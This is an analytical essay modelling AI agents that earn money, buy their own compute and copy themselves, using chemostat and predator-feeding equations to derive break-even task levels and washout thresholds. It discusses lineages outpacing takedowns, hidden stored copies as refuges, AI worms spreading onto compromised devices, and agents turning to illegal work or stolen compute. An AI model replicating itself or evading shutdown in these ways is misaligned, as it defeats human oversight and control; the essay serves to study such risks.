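# When AI copies that buy their own compute can persist: chemostat thresholds, resource competition and carrying capacity

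## AI agents that pay for their own computing

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out, such as opening web pages, running code, sending messages or placing orders. Normally a person or company starts the agent, gives it a job and pays for its computing. Some developers now build agents that hold money, earn more by selling work online, and spend it on the machines they run on. If such an agent earned more than it spent, it could use the difference to start a second agent like itself, which could then do the same. The result would be a population of agents, with births and deaths, living on a limited supply of paid work. Ecologists have long studied populations that live on a limited supply of food, and much of their theory also applies to these agents, with income in place of food.

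### What it takes to run an agent

The language model inside an agent is a long list of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training and stores in a file. To run the model, a computer loads the file and does a great deal of arithmetic on the incoming text, producing the answer in fragments of words called tokens. This process is called inference. Large models need expensive chips for inference, so most users send their text over the internet to a company that has the chips, and pay by the token. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can run those models on suitable hardware, either their own or rented.

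An agent also needs an ordinary computer to run its own program and store its notes. Cloud companies rent these by the hour or the month. "Compute" here means all the processor time, memory and hosting that an agent pays for.

Copying an agent's software costs almost nothing. Its program, instructions and notes may fit in a small file, and an agent that rents inference from a provider doesn't need the weights, since its copy can send text to the same provider. Keeping the copy running costs money, so an agent with a wallet and no sponsor can have only as many running copies as the copies can pay for.

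### Earning, paying, saving, copying

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a persistent AI system that acquires and allocates the resources for its own operation without needing continued human involvement. The agent sells work online and is paid into a cryptocurrency wallet. Whoever holds the wallet's secret key controls the money, so the agent doesn't need the identity document a bank would require. It pays for inference, tools and hosting, and keeps a reserve for failures and periods of low income. Once its savings exceed what the paper calls a replication budget, it rents another machine, copies its program and settings there, and starts a new instance.

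A diagram in the March 2026 version of the paper by Qu and colleagues shows an agent that earns $5 for a job such as poster design and pays $0.75 in running costs, leaving $4.25. These figures are illustrative, not measured. If a new copy cost $17 to start, the profit from four such jobs would pay for it.

The paper distinguishes this from a business that adds servers when it has more customers, because each new instance earns for itself, adapts for itself and can start further instances. Below, a copy is a running instance that earns money, pays for its own computing and can reproduce, and a lineage is all the copies that descend from one agent, with the same model, tools and way of earning.

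Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels of independence. At Level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, compute and means of payment, and can end the agent by stopping the process or revoking its passwords. Most agents in use today are at Level 1.

Level 2 begins when the agent controls its own funds and breaks even. Over some chosen period, a day or a week, the paper requires

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + hosting + transaction fees + retries

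The last term is easy to overlook, but an agent that fails a job and starts again pays for the tokens both times, so an unreliable agent can lose money on work that looks profitable. A Level 2 agent also runs on one host or behind one account, so whoever closes the account stops the agent, no matter how much money it has.

At Level 3 the agent gets round this weakness by copying itself. It can rent new machines without help, pass on its keys and memory, and carry on elsewhere. Survival then becomes a property of the lineage, and the paper's condition for it is a race between two rates:

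λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where λ_spawn is the rate at which the lineage brings new, viable copies online and λ_takedown is the rate at which hosts, platforms or authorities shut copies down. If they shut down five a week, the lineage has to start more than five a week that work. Level 4 adds the ability to revise strategies, tools and code when prices or platform rules change, and at that point the developer can walk away.

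The paper presents the two conditions separately, at different levels, but they depend on each other. A copy that exactly breaks even, in the paper's sense, has no money left to start new copies, so a lineage of such copies shrinks with every shutdown. Suppose a new copy costs $50 to start, and each running copy has a 1% chance of being shut down each hour. Each copy must then earn 50 cents an hour above its running cost just to pay for replacements.

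Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for who owns the money. Each copy may have an independent wallet and keep all it earns. All copies may share one wallet that the developer set up and can empty to halt the whole lineage. Or each copy may keep a private wallet and pass part of its surplus to the developer, as a kind of tax. They expect the shared wallet and the tax to appear before the independent wallet, because both pay the developer. The independent wallet is closest to biology, because each copy's survival depends on its own income, as a cell's depends on its own food.

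Whether any agent can meet even the first condition for long depends on what it actually earns, and the paper's assessment of this changed between versions. The March version stated that agents could cover their operating costs on a range of benchmark tasks. The April version is more cautious, and finds limited evidence that agents can stay economically autonomous over extended periods in realistic settings. It adds that being profitable in a narrow line of work, or only intermittently, would be enough. That seems right, but a modest number of copies could meet all the demand for a narrow line of work.

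### An agent built to this design

Conway Research's *Automaton* is open-source software that implements most of this loop. On first start, the program creates a cryptocurrency wallet, uses it to get access to paid services, and starts following a "genesis prompt", the opening instruction from the person who launched it. It then repeats a cycle in which the model reads its situation, including its credit balance, calls a tool and observes the result. The tools include a Linux machine, web domains, inference and financial transactions. A separate background process, the heartbeat, checks health and credit even while the main cycle sleeps.

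The developers' definition of an automaton includes the sentence "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." The software enforces this through four tiers, which depend on the credit balance alone:

| Tier | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| normal | Uses a leading model, with all functions on and a fast heartbeat |
| low_compute | Switches to a cheaper model, slows the heartbeat, drops non-essential tasks |
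| critical | Keeps inference to a minimum and looks for any source of revenue |
| dead | Stops, because the balance is zero |

An automaton's running cost falls as its money runs out, much as a starving organism's metabolism slows, and this lets it run longer. But the cheaper model may win less work or do it worse.

A successful automaton reproduces by renting a new machine, putting money in the child's wallet and writing the child's genesis prompt. The child then has its own wallet, as in Qu and colleagues' first arrangement. The software records lineages, which Conway Research expects to evolve: "Selection pressure decides which lineages survive."

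The design has features of Levels 3 and 4 on Qu and colleagues' scale, since automatons can also edit their own code. It could be rated lower in practice because automatons run on Conway Cloud, the project's own hosting service, so a single operator could stop many of them at once. The creator can also use a software command to add money to an automaton's account, so a long-lived automaton may have survived on its creator's money rather than its own earnings. The project's description gives no figures for what automatons earn.

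Some real agents do look for work. In September 2026 Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, published an email from an agent, "about 12 days old", that was seeking freelance work to pay for its tokens. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’* (Bronsdon, 2026) recounts how the newsletter writer Conor Bronsdon wrote to the agent and bought an essay from it for $8. One sale to a customer attracted by the novelty is weak evidence that an agent can earn enough to pay for its tokens, but it does show every step of the earning half of the loop, from finding a client to taking the money.

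Conway Research gives its automatons a short constitution, which requires them to support themselves only through honest work that others voluntarily pay for, and never to break into another system without permission. The second rule prohibits another way an AI system could multiply, which is to run copies of itself on computers it has broken into.

### Reproduction by purchase and by contact

For decades, computer worms have copied themselves from one machine to the next without human help or the owners' consent. An AI worm would also copy or download a language model's weights onto each machine it took over, and run the model there. In a study for Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) conclude that small models may be months away from doing this on cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. They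 expect such a replicator to be slow, with a doubling time of days, and hard to stop, because it would have no central point to shut off.

The doubling time is an estimate for a replicator that does not yet exist. In the most complete test, a model called GLM-5.2 spread to all eight devices of a closed, simulated network in four of five trials. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports two limits that the Anthropic researchers gave. The simulated devices lacked ordinary protection, so the success rate is an upper bound, and the model that directed the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small to hold it. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating-system project Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments contained no self-replication at all and that the set-up was bound to succeed. The researchers grant part of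 this, writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026).

For the theory of populations the interesting thing is what sets the pace of growth. A replicator that spreads by contact grows in proportion to two quantities multiplied together, the number of copies already running and the number of vulnerable machines they can still reach:

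new copies per hour = success rate × copies × vulnerable machines left

Each success removes a machine from the last factor, the supply of vulnerable machines without a copy. Each copy therefore spreads fastest at the start and slows as more of the machines it reaches already carry one. The total number of new copies per hour still rises until about half the machines are taken, then falls. Owners also shrink the supply when they repair their devices.

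A buyer has no need of vulnerable machines, because the cloud company is glad to rent it one. Its pace depends on money:

new copies per hour, for each copy = (income − running cost) / start-up cost

If a copy earns a surplus of $1 an hour and needs $50 to start another, it can do so after 50 hours. Both copies then save, so the population doubles about every two days as long as income holds up and nobody shuts a copy down. This is similar to Zhou and Freeman's "days", but the causes are unrelated. If the surplus falls to 50 cents an hour, the doubling time rises to 100 hours. If it falls to zero, growth stops, even if a million machines are available to rent.

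Upkeep separates worms from agents that pay for their own computing even more sharply. The owner of an infected television box pays for its electricity, so a replicator on the box has no bills and can persist even if it is very bad at everything except spreading. In one of the Anthropic experiments, fifteen linked television boxes ran a mid-sized model at 0.39 tokens a second, or about 1,400 an hour. A worm might persist at that speed, but an agent that had to sell its output to pay rent probably would not, since its customers can get the same work in seconds from an ordinary provider.

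Real agents could both buy and steal compute. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking revenue may find that illegal work pays better, and stealing some of its compute would lower its running costs. But buying compute is better modelled as organisms feeding on a resource than as an epidemic spreading by contact.

### Copies as microbes on a fed nutrient

In a chemostat, fresh nutrient flows into a vessel of bacteria at a steady rate, and the contents drain out at the same rate. Each cell uses some of the nutrient it takes up to stay alive and the rest to grow, and it divides when it has grown enough. The outflow removes some cells regardless of how well they are growing. An AI copy that buys its own compute goes through the same steps. It earns income from paid tasks, spends part of it to stay active, saves the rest, and starts a new copy when it has saved the start-up cost. Shutdowns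 and account closures remove some copies whether or not they are solvent.

The supply of paid tasks also resembles the nutrient inflow to a chemostat. Vulnerable devices are a stock that an infection uses up, but paid tasks arrive as a stream. Clients post new ones every hour, and to a first approximation they post the same number whether ten copies are waiting or ten thousand. Bacteria in a chemostat don't affect the inflow either, but they do change how much nutrient is left around them. The break-even condition of Qu and colleagues leaves out this effect because it treats an agent's revenue as given. A copy that is alone on a freelance platform can choose among all the open tasks, while a copy with nine hundred rivals takes what they have left. Revenue therefore depends on how many tasks are open at a given moment, and so on how many copies there are. There should then be a break-even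 level of open tasks, below which a lineage shrinks.

*What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, a scenario on the online forum LessWrong, imagines agents that pay for their own existence and pass better tools and strategies to their descendants. After six months, one "Agent A" has thousands of descendants. Agents that earn money and copy themselves could become that numerous, but they might never reach even ten copies. The outcome depends on the answers to three questions that microbiologists also ask about a chemostat.

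- Can the population persist? Even with every task to itself, a lineage may lose copies faster than its surplus can replace them.
- Which lineage wins? Two lineages with different models, costs and skills may draw on the same tasks, and one may push the other below its break-even level.
- How large can the population grow? A given stream of paid work covers the running costs of only so many copies.

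## The chemostat and the condition for washout

A chemostat is a constantly stirred vessel in which bacteria grow. A pump feeds in sterile growth medium, and an overflow keeps the volume fixed. The medium contains plenty of everything the bacteria need except one nutrient, whose shortage limits their growth. An experimenter can set the food supply and the rate of loss, count the population, and work out in advance whether it will survive.

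Jacques Monod in Paris and Aaron Novick and Leo Szilard in Chicago independently invented the chemostat, and both published in 1950 (Fernández-Martínez, Javelle and Hoskisson 2024, *Microbial Primer*). Novick and Szilard wanted to keep bacteria growing slowly for days while they counted mutants (*Experiments with the Chemostat on Spontaneous Mutations of Bacteria*, 1950). They used a strain of *E. coli* that cannot make the amino acid tryptophan, and fed it so little of it that this supply alone limited the strain's growth rate. In 1956 Herbert, Elsworth and Telling published a fuller theory of continuous culture and an experimental test of it.

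### Two equations

The theory describes the flow by the dilution rate D, which is the flow per hour divided by the volume of the vessel. If half a litre an hour passes through a one-litre vessel, D is 0.5 per hour. Because the vessel is stirred, every cell has the same chance of being carried out, and at D = 0.5 per hour a cell stays two hours on average. D therefore acts as a death rate, which the experimenter sets by adjusting the pump.

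Let S be the concentration of the limiting nutrient in the vessel and X the concentration of cells, both in grams per litre. They change according to

dS/dt = D(S_in − S) − μ(S)X/Y

dX/dt = μ(S)X − DX

The left-hand sides are the changes per hour in nutrient and in cells. S_in is the nutrient concentration in the feed, so D(S_in − S) is the nutrient the flow brings in minus the nutrient it carries away unused. The growth rate μ(S) is the mass of new cells that one gram of cells produces per hour when the nutrient concentration is S. The yield Y is the mass of cells made from one gram of nutrient, so producing μ(S)X of new cells uses μ(S)X/Y of nutrient. In the second equation, growth adds cells and outflow removes them.

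The growth rate needs a formula of its own, and Monod supplied the usual one:

μ(S) = μ_max S/(K + S)

Growth rises almost in proportion to nutrient concentration when nutrient is scarce, then levels off at the maximum rate μ_max when nutrient is plentiful, because the cells are already working as fast as they can. The half-saturation constant K is the concentration at which growth reaches half its maximum, since the fraction equals one half when S = K. An organism with a small K therefore grows well on trace amounts of nutrient.

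Monod chose this curve because it fitted his measurements, though it has the same form as the standard equation for the speed of an enzyme. Novick and Szilard measured a similar curve for their tryptophan-starved strain. Growth levelled off at about 0.86 per hour once tryptophan exceeded 10 micrograms per litre, and was half that rate at about 1 microgram per litre. At that lower concentration, a volume the size of one bacterium contains about three molecules of tryptophan.

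### Leftover nutrient and the number of cells

After the pump has run for a while, the culture settles into a steady state in which neither S nor X changes. If there are any cells, setting dX/dt to zero gives μ(S)X = DX, and dividing by X gives

μ(S) = D

So the bacteria grow exactly as fast as the flow removes them. Putting Monod's curve into this condition and solving for S takes two lines:

μ_max S = D(K + S)

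S* = KD/(μ_max − D)

S* is the break-even concentration. The population grows above it and shrinks below it. S* depends on the organism, through μ_max and K, and on the dilution rate, but not on the concentration of the feed, S_in.

The feed comes back in when the nutrient equation is set to zero. With μ(S) = D, it becomes D(S_in − S*) = DX/Y, so

X* = Y(S_in − S*)

A richer feed therefore produces more cells but leaves no more food in the vessel. Novick and Szilard explained that suddenly enriching the feed at first raises the nutrient concentration in the vessel, so the bacteria grow faster than the flow removes them. The larger population then takes up more nutrient, and the concentration falls until growth again matches the outflow. This happens at the old concentration, the only one at which the growth rate equals D. They calculated from the amount of tryptophan in each new cell that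 a feed of 100 micrograms per litre would support 50 million bacteria per cubic centimetre, and a feed ten times as rich would support ten times as many.

### The threshold

The steady state with cells in it exists only if X* is positive, which requires S* to be less than S_in. The vessel can never hold nutrient at a higher concentration than the feed, so if an organism needs more than that to break even, it cannot persist. Written as a limit on the dilution rate, the condition is

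D < μ_max S_in/(K + S_in)

The right-hand side is Monod's growth rate at the nutrient concentration of the fresh feed. This is the relevant rate because a few cells dropped into a vessel of fresh medium use up almost no nutrient, so they grow as fast as this feed allows. Washout occurs if the flow still removes them faster than they multiply, and the population disappears even though nutrient is plentiful.

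As an example, take an organism with μ_max = 1.0 per hour, K = 0.2 g/L and a yield of 0.5, on a feed of 10 g/L at D = 0.5 per hour. Then

S* = 0.2 × 0.5/(1.0 − 0.5) = 0.2 g/L

X* = 0.5 × (10 − 0.2) = 4.9 g/L

washout at D = 1.0 × 10/(0.2 + 10) ≈ 0.98 per hour

Doubling the feed to 20 g/L leaves the nutrient at 0.2 g/L and raises the cells to 9.9 g/L. Speeding up the pump has a different effect:

| Dilution rate (per hour) | Nutrient left (g/L) | Cells (g/L) |
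|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 4.9 |
| 0.90 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.95 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 0.97 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.98 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0 |

At D = 0.9 the culture is close to washout but still has more than four-fifths of the cells it had at D = 0.5. Nearly all the decline comes in the last tenth of the range. Population size is therefore a poor guide to how close a population is to washout. The leftover nutrient is a much earlier warning sign, since it has already risen ninefold by D = 0.9.

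Microbiologists often use a simpler rule, which Fernández-Martínez and colleagues also give, that a culture washes out when D exceeds μ_max. This is nearly exact when the feed is rich. Here the actual threshold is 0.98 and μ_max is 1.0. But if the feed contained only 0.2 g/L, the same organism would wash out at D = 0.5. So a population can wash out because the flow is too fast for it at any feed concentration, or because the feed is too dilute for it to keep up with a flow it could otherwise withstand.

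If a culture starts with some cells, its outcome on either side of the threshold doesn't depend on its other starting conditions. In *The dynamics of single-substrate continuous cultures*, Shoemaker, Reeves and colleagues (2003) find that, for rich feeds, every culture below the threshold reaches the same steady state with cells, and every culture above it loses all its cells. In the simple model, the culture also approaches its steady state smoothly. *Noise-driven oscillations in microbial population dynamics* (2011) attributes this to the pump, which removes nutrient and cells at the same rate. Where nutrient drains away more slowly than cells do, as it may in nature, the population can overshoot and oscillate before it settles.

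### How closely real cultures follow the theory

Hal Smith and Paul Waltman, who wrote a textbook on the mathematics of the chemostat, claimed in 1995 that "the experiments confirm that the mathematics and the biology are in agreement". The measurements support that claim better for the washout threshold than for the details of the growth curve.

In a thesis on *E. coli*, Robert S. Lipe measured a maximum growth rate of 0.69 per hour in batch culture, where nothing flows in or out. Lipe found the same rate in continuous culture, and the bacteria washed out when D exceeded 0.69, as predicted. A more recent experiment, *Putting theory to the test* (2024), tried a dilution rate below the threshold with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which grew at 0.17 per hour in batch culture. In both trials at D = 0.12, the population dipped when the flow began and then held steady for about a week.

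But Lipe also plotted growth against leftover nutrient, and although the curve rose to a plateau, neither Monod's equation nor the alternatives fitted it. K also varies, although it is called a constant. *Nutrient-Limited Operational Strategies for the Microbial Production of Biochemicals* gives published values for *E. coli* on glucose from 0.05 to more than 8 milligrams per litre, and attributes such variation to temperature, acidity and how far the cells have adapted.

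These errors affect the predicted leftover nutrient, S*, much more than the predicted washout threshold. When the dilution rate is half the maximum growth rate, S* equals K, so a 160-fold uncertainty in K makes S* equally uncertain. The threshold depends only on the growth rate in fresh feed. With 10 g/L of glucose, both extremes of K put it within a tenth of a percent of μ_max. Predicting whether a population can persist in a rich supply therefore requires a good measurement of its growth rate there, but the rest of the curve can be quite wrong.

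### Growth on the vessel wall

The largest departures from the theory come from bacteria that stick to the glass. The equations assume that every cell floats freely and can be swept out, but many bacteria form a film on surfaces, and the flow passes over them.

Bryers (1984), in *Biofilm Formation and Chemostat Dynamics*, analysed an extreme case in which the microbiologist Molin grew *Pseudomonas putida*, which has a maximum growth rate of 0.59 per hour, and raised the dilution rate step by step to 2.2 per hour. The culture never washed out, even at nearly four times the rate at which it should have disappeared. A film had formed on every surface of the vessel. Bryers calculated that the film accounted for half of all nutrient consumption at a dilution rate of 1.2 per hour, and for 74% at 2.2 per hour.

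An extra term in the cell equation shows why a film has so much effect. Suppose the wall holds a fixed mass of cells W, in grams per litre of vessel, and all their offspring drop into the liquid. Then

dX/dt = μ(S)X + μ(S)W − DX

which is zero when X = μ(S)W/(D − μ(S)). However fast the pump runs, this never reaches zero. In the worked example, a film of 0.1 g/L would keep about 0.1 g/L of cells in suspension at D = 2, twice the maximum growth rate. The floating population can't sustain itself at that speed, but the wall continually replaces what the flow takes.

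This is essentially the model that Topiwala and Hamer introduced, and its conclusion depends on the film being permanent. *Competition of two microbial populations for a single resource in a chemostat* compares it with a model in which cells attach and detach, and there a wall-growing population can wash out after all. A refuge therefore removes the threshold only if nothing can empty the refuge. (Stored copies of an AI agent, which cost little to keep and are hard to find, raise the same issue.)

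Weaker films make the threshold less sharp but don't remove it. *A study of the effect of dilution rate on bacterial populations* reports slime on the vessel walls and cell counts that fell gradually over several dilution rates instead of dropping sharply at the critical one. Films also grow most near the threshold, where an experimenter looks for washout, because the floating cells thin out and leave more food for the attached ones. In *Role of Dilution Rate and Nutrient Availability in the Formation of Microbial Biofilms*, the film in a culture of *Enterococcus faecalis* was 21 times larger after one day at D = 0.81, near the calculated threshold, than at D = 0.09.

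Lipe found that after washout began, cells left the vessel more slowly than the equations predicted. Either a film of cells on the wall or imperfect mixing would produce that result.

### The cost of staying alive

In the basic equations a cell that takes up nutrient turns a fixed share of it into new cells. Real cells also spend energy on repair and on keeping their internal chemistry in order, whether or not they are growing. Microbiologists call this maintenance, and it corresponds to the running cost of an AI copy. A common way to include it, which *Defining lower limits of biodegradation* applies to bacteria feeding on the herbicide atrazine, is to subtract it from uptake before growth begins:

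μ(S) = Y(q(S) − m_s)

Here q(S) is the amount of nutrient a gram of cells takes up per hour, which follows a saturating curve like Monod's, and m_s is the part of that uptake used for maintenance.

Suppose the organism in the example takes up nutrient exactly as before but needs 0.1 g of nutrient per gram of cells per hour for maintenance. At D = 0.5 the break-even concentration rises from 0.20 to 0.24 g/L, and the population falls from 4.9 to 4.4 g/L. Washout occurs at a dilution rate of 0.93 per hour instead of 0.98. These changes are modest, but at D = 0.05 maintenance halves the population, from 5.0 to 2.5 g/L, because nutrient arrives so slowly that the cells use half of what they take up to stay alive. Maintenance also sets a minimum nutrient concentration, about 0.01 g/L, below which the cells cannot maintain themselves, let alone replace losses.

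Slow-growing cells use a larger share of their food for maintenance, so the measured yield should rise with the dilution rate, and it often does. In Molin's cultures it rose from about 0.2 at D = 0.1 to between 0.40 and 0.45 at D = 1.0. But Bryers reproduced that rise with no maintenance and a constant true yield of 0.32, because cells shed from the wall inflate the count of floating cells at high flow. The review *Energetics of bacterial growth* accepts that maintenance is real but finds that it can't explain all the variation in yield, and proposes that well-fed bacteria also waste surplus energy. A rising yield is therefore weak evidence of how much food cells use for maintenance, unless the experimenter has also prevented or corrected for growth on the wall.

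Lipe's cultures also washed out when the flow was very slow, below D = 0.02. Maintenance, as represented in the equation above, does not explain this, because at low flow it thins the population without eliminating it. Shoemaker and colleagues offer another possible explanation. Cells need a transport enzyme to take up food, and their model assumes that slow-growing cells make very little of it. For a very dilute feed of 0.01 g/L, the model gives three critical dilution rates, at about 0.0005, 0.004 and 0.50 per hour. The population persists below the lowest rate, dies out between the lower two, persists again up to 0.50 and dies out above that. Nobody has shown that this happened in Lipe's vessel, but the model implies that slowing the losses may not always save a population whose ability to feed depends on how fast it is growing.

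### Slow recovery near the threshold

Monod's curve also assumes that growth responds to the nutrient level at once, but cells take time to adjust. In one experiment that Shoemaker and colleagues discuss, a sudden increase in D from 0.4 to 0.8 per hour raised the growth rate of *E. coli* almost immediately to 0.6 per hour, but at first no higher. After such a large increase, nutrient builds up and the number of cells falls for several hours or even days, until the cells have made enough enzyme for growth to catch up with D. During that time, a culture that will survive looks the same as one that is washing out.

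Even cells that adjust instantly recover slowly when the threshold is close. Suppose the pump runs too fast for a moment and then returns to its old speed. The two equations imply that the nutrient then drifts back to S* at a rate equal to

(slope of the growth curve at S*) × (S_in − S*)

The first factor measures how strongly growth responds to a little extra nutrient, and the second is proportional to the number of cells consuming it. Both shrink as the culture nears washout, because the growth curve has flattened and few cells remain. In the worked example, the culture undoes about two-thirds of a small disturbance in 5 minutes at D = 0.5. This takes 13 hours at D = 0.95 and more than two and a half days at D = 0.97. Near washout, a second disturbance may well arrive before the culture has recovered from the first.

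Biologists have observed this slowing in living populations, though at a different kind of threshold. Veraart, Faassen and colleagues, in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, found that cyanobacteria exposed to harmfully strong light recovered from small disturbances more slowly the closer they were to the critical light level. Dai (2012) found that yeast populations fluctuated more widely, and for longer, as they approached collapse. In both experiments the population was approaching a tipping point, where it crashes from a substantial size and may not return when conditions improve slightly. In simple washout the population instead shrinks continuously to nothing, and even a few remaining cells can refill the vessel once the experimenter slows the pump.

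## Rewriting the chemostat for agents that buy compute

The chemostat equations need only a few changes to model AI copies, with open tasks replacing nutrient and running copies replacing cells.

The chemostat has a single loss rate, D, for both nutrient and cells. The new model needs two rates because tasks and copies disappear for unrelated reasons. Shutdowns and account closures remove copies, while an open task disappears when the client withdraws it or a human freelancer does it. Ecologists who study organisms outside the laboratory also use a separate death rate. *Competition for resources*, which analyses the ecologist David Tilman's version of the model, defines this rate as the average chance per unit of time that a single consumer leaves the population. The removal rate m below has the same meaning and, like Tilman's rate, does not depend on population size.

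| Symbol | Meaning for copies | Chemostat counterpart | Example value |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | open tasks (the task pool) | nutrient in the vessel | varies |
| N | running copies | cells | varies |
| I | new tasks per hour (the inflow) | nutrient in the feed | 100 |
| e | chance per hour that an open task expires | outflow of nutrient | 0.1 |
| m | chance per hour that a copy is removed | outflow of cells | 0.005 |
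| a | share of open tasks a searching copy finds per hour | uptake when food is scarce | 0.01 |
| h | hours of work per task | sets the maximum uptake | 2 |
| v | expected pay per attempt | food value of the nutrient | $10 |
| c | running cost per hour | maintenance | $2 |
| k | start-up cost of a new copy | nutrient needed to build a cell | $200 |

The example values are illustrative. They make the arithmetic easy and do not come from measurements of any agent.

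Expected pay, v, is the price of a task times the chance that the client accepts the work, so a $20 task with a 50% chance of acceptance has v = $10. The start-up cost covers everything a new copy needs before its first payment arrives, including an initial balance to keep it running. In the LessWrong scenario *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, for instance, an engineer gives Agent A $50 before leaving it on its own.

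If each copy takes on f(R) tasks per hour when R are open, the task pool changes according to

dR/dt = I − eR − f(R)N

The terms are new tasks, expired tasks and tasks that copies take. With no copies, the pool settles at I/e, where expiry balances inflow. In the example, this untouched pool holds 100/0.1 = 1,000 open tasks.

### Income from searching and working

For copies, a curve of the same shape as Monod's follows from how they spend their time. The entomologist C. S. Holling worked this out for predators in *Some Characteristics of Simple Types of Predation and Parasitism* (1959). He had people collect discs from a board, as a stand-in for predators collecting prey. *The paradox of Vito Volterra's predator-prey model* (2018) describes how the searcher removed each disc on finding it, set it aside and went on searching. The resulting formula is still called the disc equation.

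Deng, in *Lecture Notes on Predation Functional Forms*, gives Holling's derivation, which needs only one idea, that a predator busy with one prey can't look for the next. Suppose a copy takes on X tasks in T hours. Each task occupies it for h hours, so it has T − hX hours left for searching. In each of those hours it finds aR tasks. Therefore

X = aR(T − hX)

Solving for X and dividing by T gives the number of tasks per hour:

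f(R) = aR/(1 + ahR)

With 1,000 tasks open, a searching copy in the example finds ten an hour, or one every 6 minutes. It then spends 2 hours doing the task, so each one takes 2.1 hours and the copy does 0.48 an hour. With only 50 tasks open, finding one takes 2 hours, as long as doing it, and the rate falls to 0.25. A copy can't do more than one task every 2 hours, however many are open.

Multiplying f(R) by the expected pay, v, gives the copy's income, v f(R). Income levels off at v/h, which is $5 an hour here, once the copy is always busy.

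McNickle and Brown (2014) point out in *When Michaelis and Menten met Holling* that plant nutrition researchers and animal foraging researchers had been using rearranged forms of the same equation. The maximum rate is 1/h, and the half-saturation constant K in Monod's curve is 1/(ah). For the example copies, these are 0.5 tasks an hour and 50 open tasks. Holling's form is more useful for agents because a developer could time searching and working separately.

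Real searches vary in length, but this barely changes the shape of the curve. *Rejuvenating functional responses with renewal theory* (2017) assumes random search times and a constant handling time, and recovers a curve close to Holling's. Intake in that model also varies less when prey is plentiful. Copies should likewise have steadier incomes when work is plentiful, because they spend less of their time searching, and search time is the part that depends on luck.

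NIMBioS's teaching page *TYPE II FUNCTIONAL RESPONSE* lists two assumptions behind the disc equation. Search rate and handling time must not depend on the number of prey, and the predator must not noticeably deplete them. Depletion is not a problem here because the task-pool equation tracks it. The assumption of a constant search rate is more doubtful. If a platform shows every visitor the same twenty listings, a copy may find work no faster among a thousand open tasks than among a hundred.

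### The break-even task level

The growth per copy is the number of new copies that its surplus can pay for each hour, minus the removal rate:

(1/N) dN/dt = (v f(R) − c)/k − m

This has the same form as the chemostat equation with maintenance, though the proportions may differ considerably. In *Defining lower limits of biodegradation*, the bacterium *Arthrobacter aurescens* needed 0.25 grams of atrazine per gram of cells per hour for maintenance, about 6% of its maximum uptake rate. The example copy spends $2 of a possible $5, or 40%, on staying active. If real agents are at all like this example, running costs affect their survival far more than maintenance affects the survival of a well-fed bacterium.

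The population stops growing when the right-hand side is zero, that is, when

v f(R*) = c + mk

Each copy must earn c to pay for its own compute and a further mk to replace the copies that hosts and platforms remove. In the example, 0.5% of copies disappear every hour and each replacement costs $200, so replacement adds $1 an hour per copy to the $2 running cost. Substituting the disc equation and solving for R* gives the break-even task level:

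R* = (c + mk)/(a[v − h(c + mk)])

= 3/(0.01 × [10 − 2 × 3]) = 75 open tasks

The bracket can be read as a budget for one task. The copy must earn $3 for every hour it exists. Two hours of work use $6 of the $10, which leaves $4, enough for 1 hour and 20 minutes of searching. A copy finds a task in that time when 75 tasks are open.

The formula is the chemostat's break-even concentration in other symbols. Orr, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Growth-density inversion in Escherichia coli reveals superlinear, not sublinear, density dependence*, give it for a consumer with its own death rate M:

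R* = MK/(μ_max − M)

Here K is 50 tasks, the maximum growth rate is v/(hk), or 0.025 per hour, and M is m + c/k, or 0.015 per hour. The formula again gives 75 tasks. This version treats the running cost, c/k, as a death rate of 1% an hour. That makes sense if the start-up money stays in the new copy's wallet, because a copy that earned nothing would then spend its $200 in 100 hours. If setup used most of the $200, a copy in deficit would fail sooner, but the break-even level would not change.

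A copy can cover its own running cost well below R*. Setting m to zero in the formula gives a break-even point of 33 tasks. Between 33 and 75 tasks, each copy makes a profit on average, but the lineage still shrinks because the profits don't pay for enough replacements. These copies would all pass Qu and colleagues' break-even test.

The atrazine study shows a similar gap in bacteria. In an ordinary chemostat, the bacteria left about 30 micrograms of atrazine per litre. When a filter kept the cells in the vessel, so that they hardly needed to reproduce, they left about 12. The cells' maintenance needs also halved, which may explain some of the difference.

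### Buying compute by the term

Growth requires that income divided by the cost of compute exceed one. When copies buy compute in fixed terms, this condition is equivalent to the rule about surplus and start-up cost.

Suppose a host rents machines only for terms of T hours, at a price of cT, and a new copy needs nothing except a term of its own. At the end of each term a copy spends everything it has earned on further terms. It has earned v f(R)T, so it can buy

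v f(R)T/(cT) = v f(R)/c

terms. It uses one to keep itself running and gives the others to new copies. If no copies are removed, the population is multiplied by this ratio every term, and it grows when the ratio is above one. Taking away the term that the copy keeps for itself leaves

v f(R)/c − 1 = (v f(R) − c)T/(cT)

which is the surplus from one term divided by the price of a term. That is the growth equation again, counted per term instead of per hour, with k = cT.

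The example uses a term of 100 hours, which costs $200 at $2 an hour. A copy with the untouched pool to itself earns $476 in that time, enough to buy 2.38 terms. It buys one term for itself and starts 1.38 new copies on average with the rest.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses the ratio form in a model of competing AI lineages. It defines an AI instance as a fixed amount of compute, and the instance's yield as the number of new instances its resources can finance in a normal cycle. An instance may use a fraction of its resources to provide a service to people, which lowers its yield by that fraction. A copy with a ratio of 2.38 could spend up to 58% of its income on such services before its ratio fell to one.

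Removal raises the bar above one. In the hourly model the requirement is

v f(R)/c > 1 + mk/c

which is 1.5 in the example. If copies really do wait 100 hours between purchases, it is higher still. About 39% of them disappear during a term and take their earnings with them, so the survivors need a ratio of 1.65, or an income of $3.30 an hour instead of $3.00.

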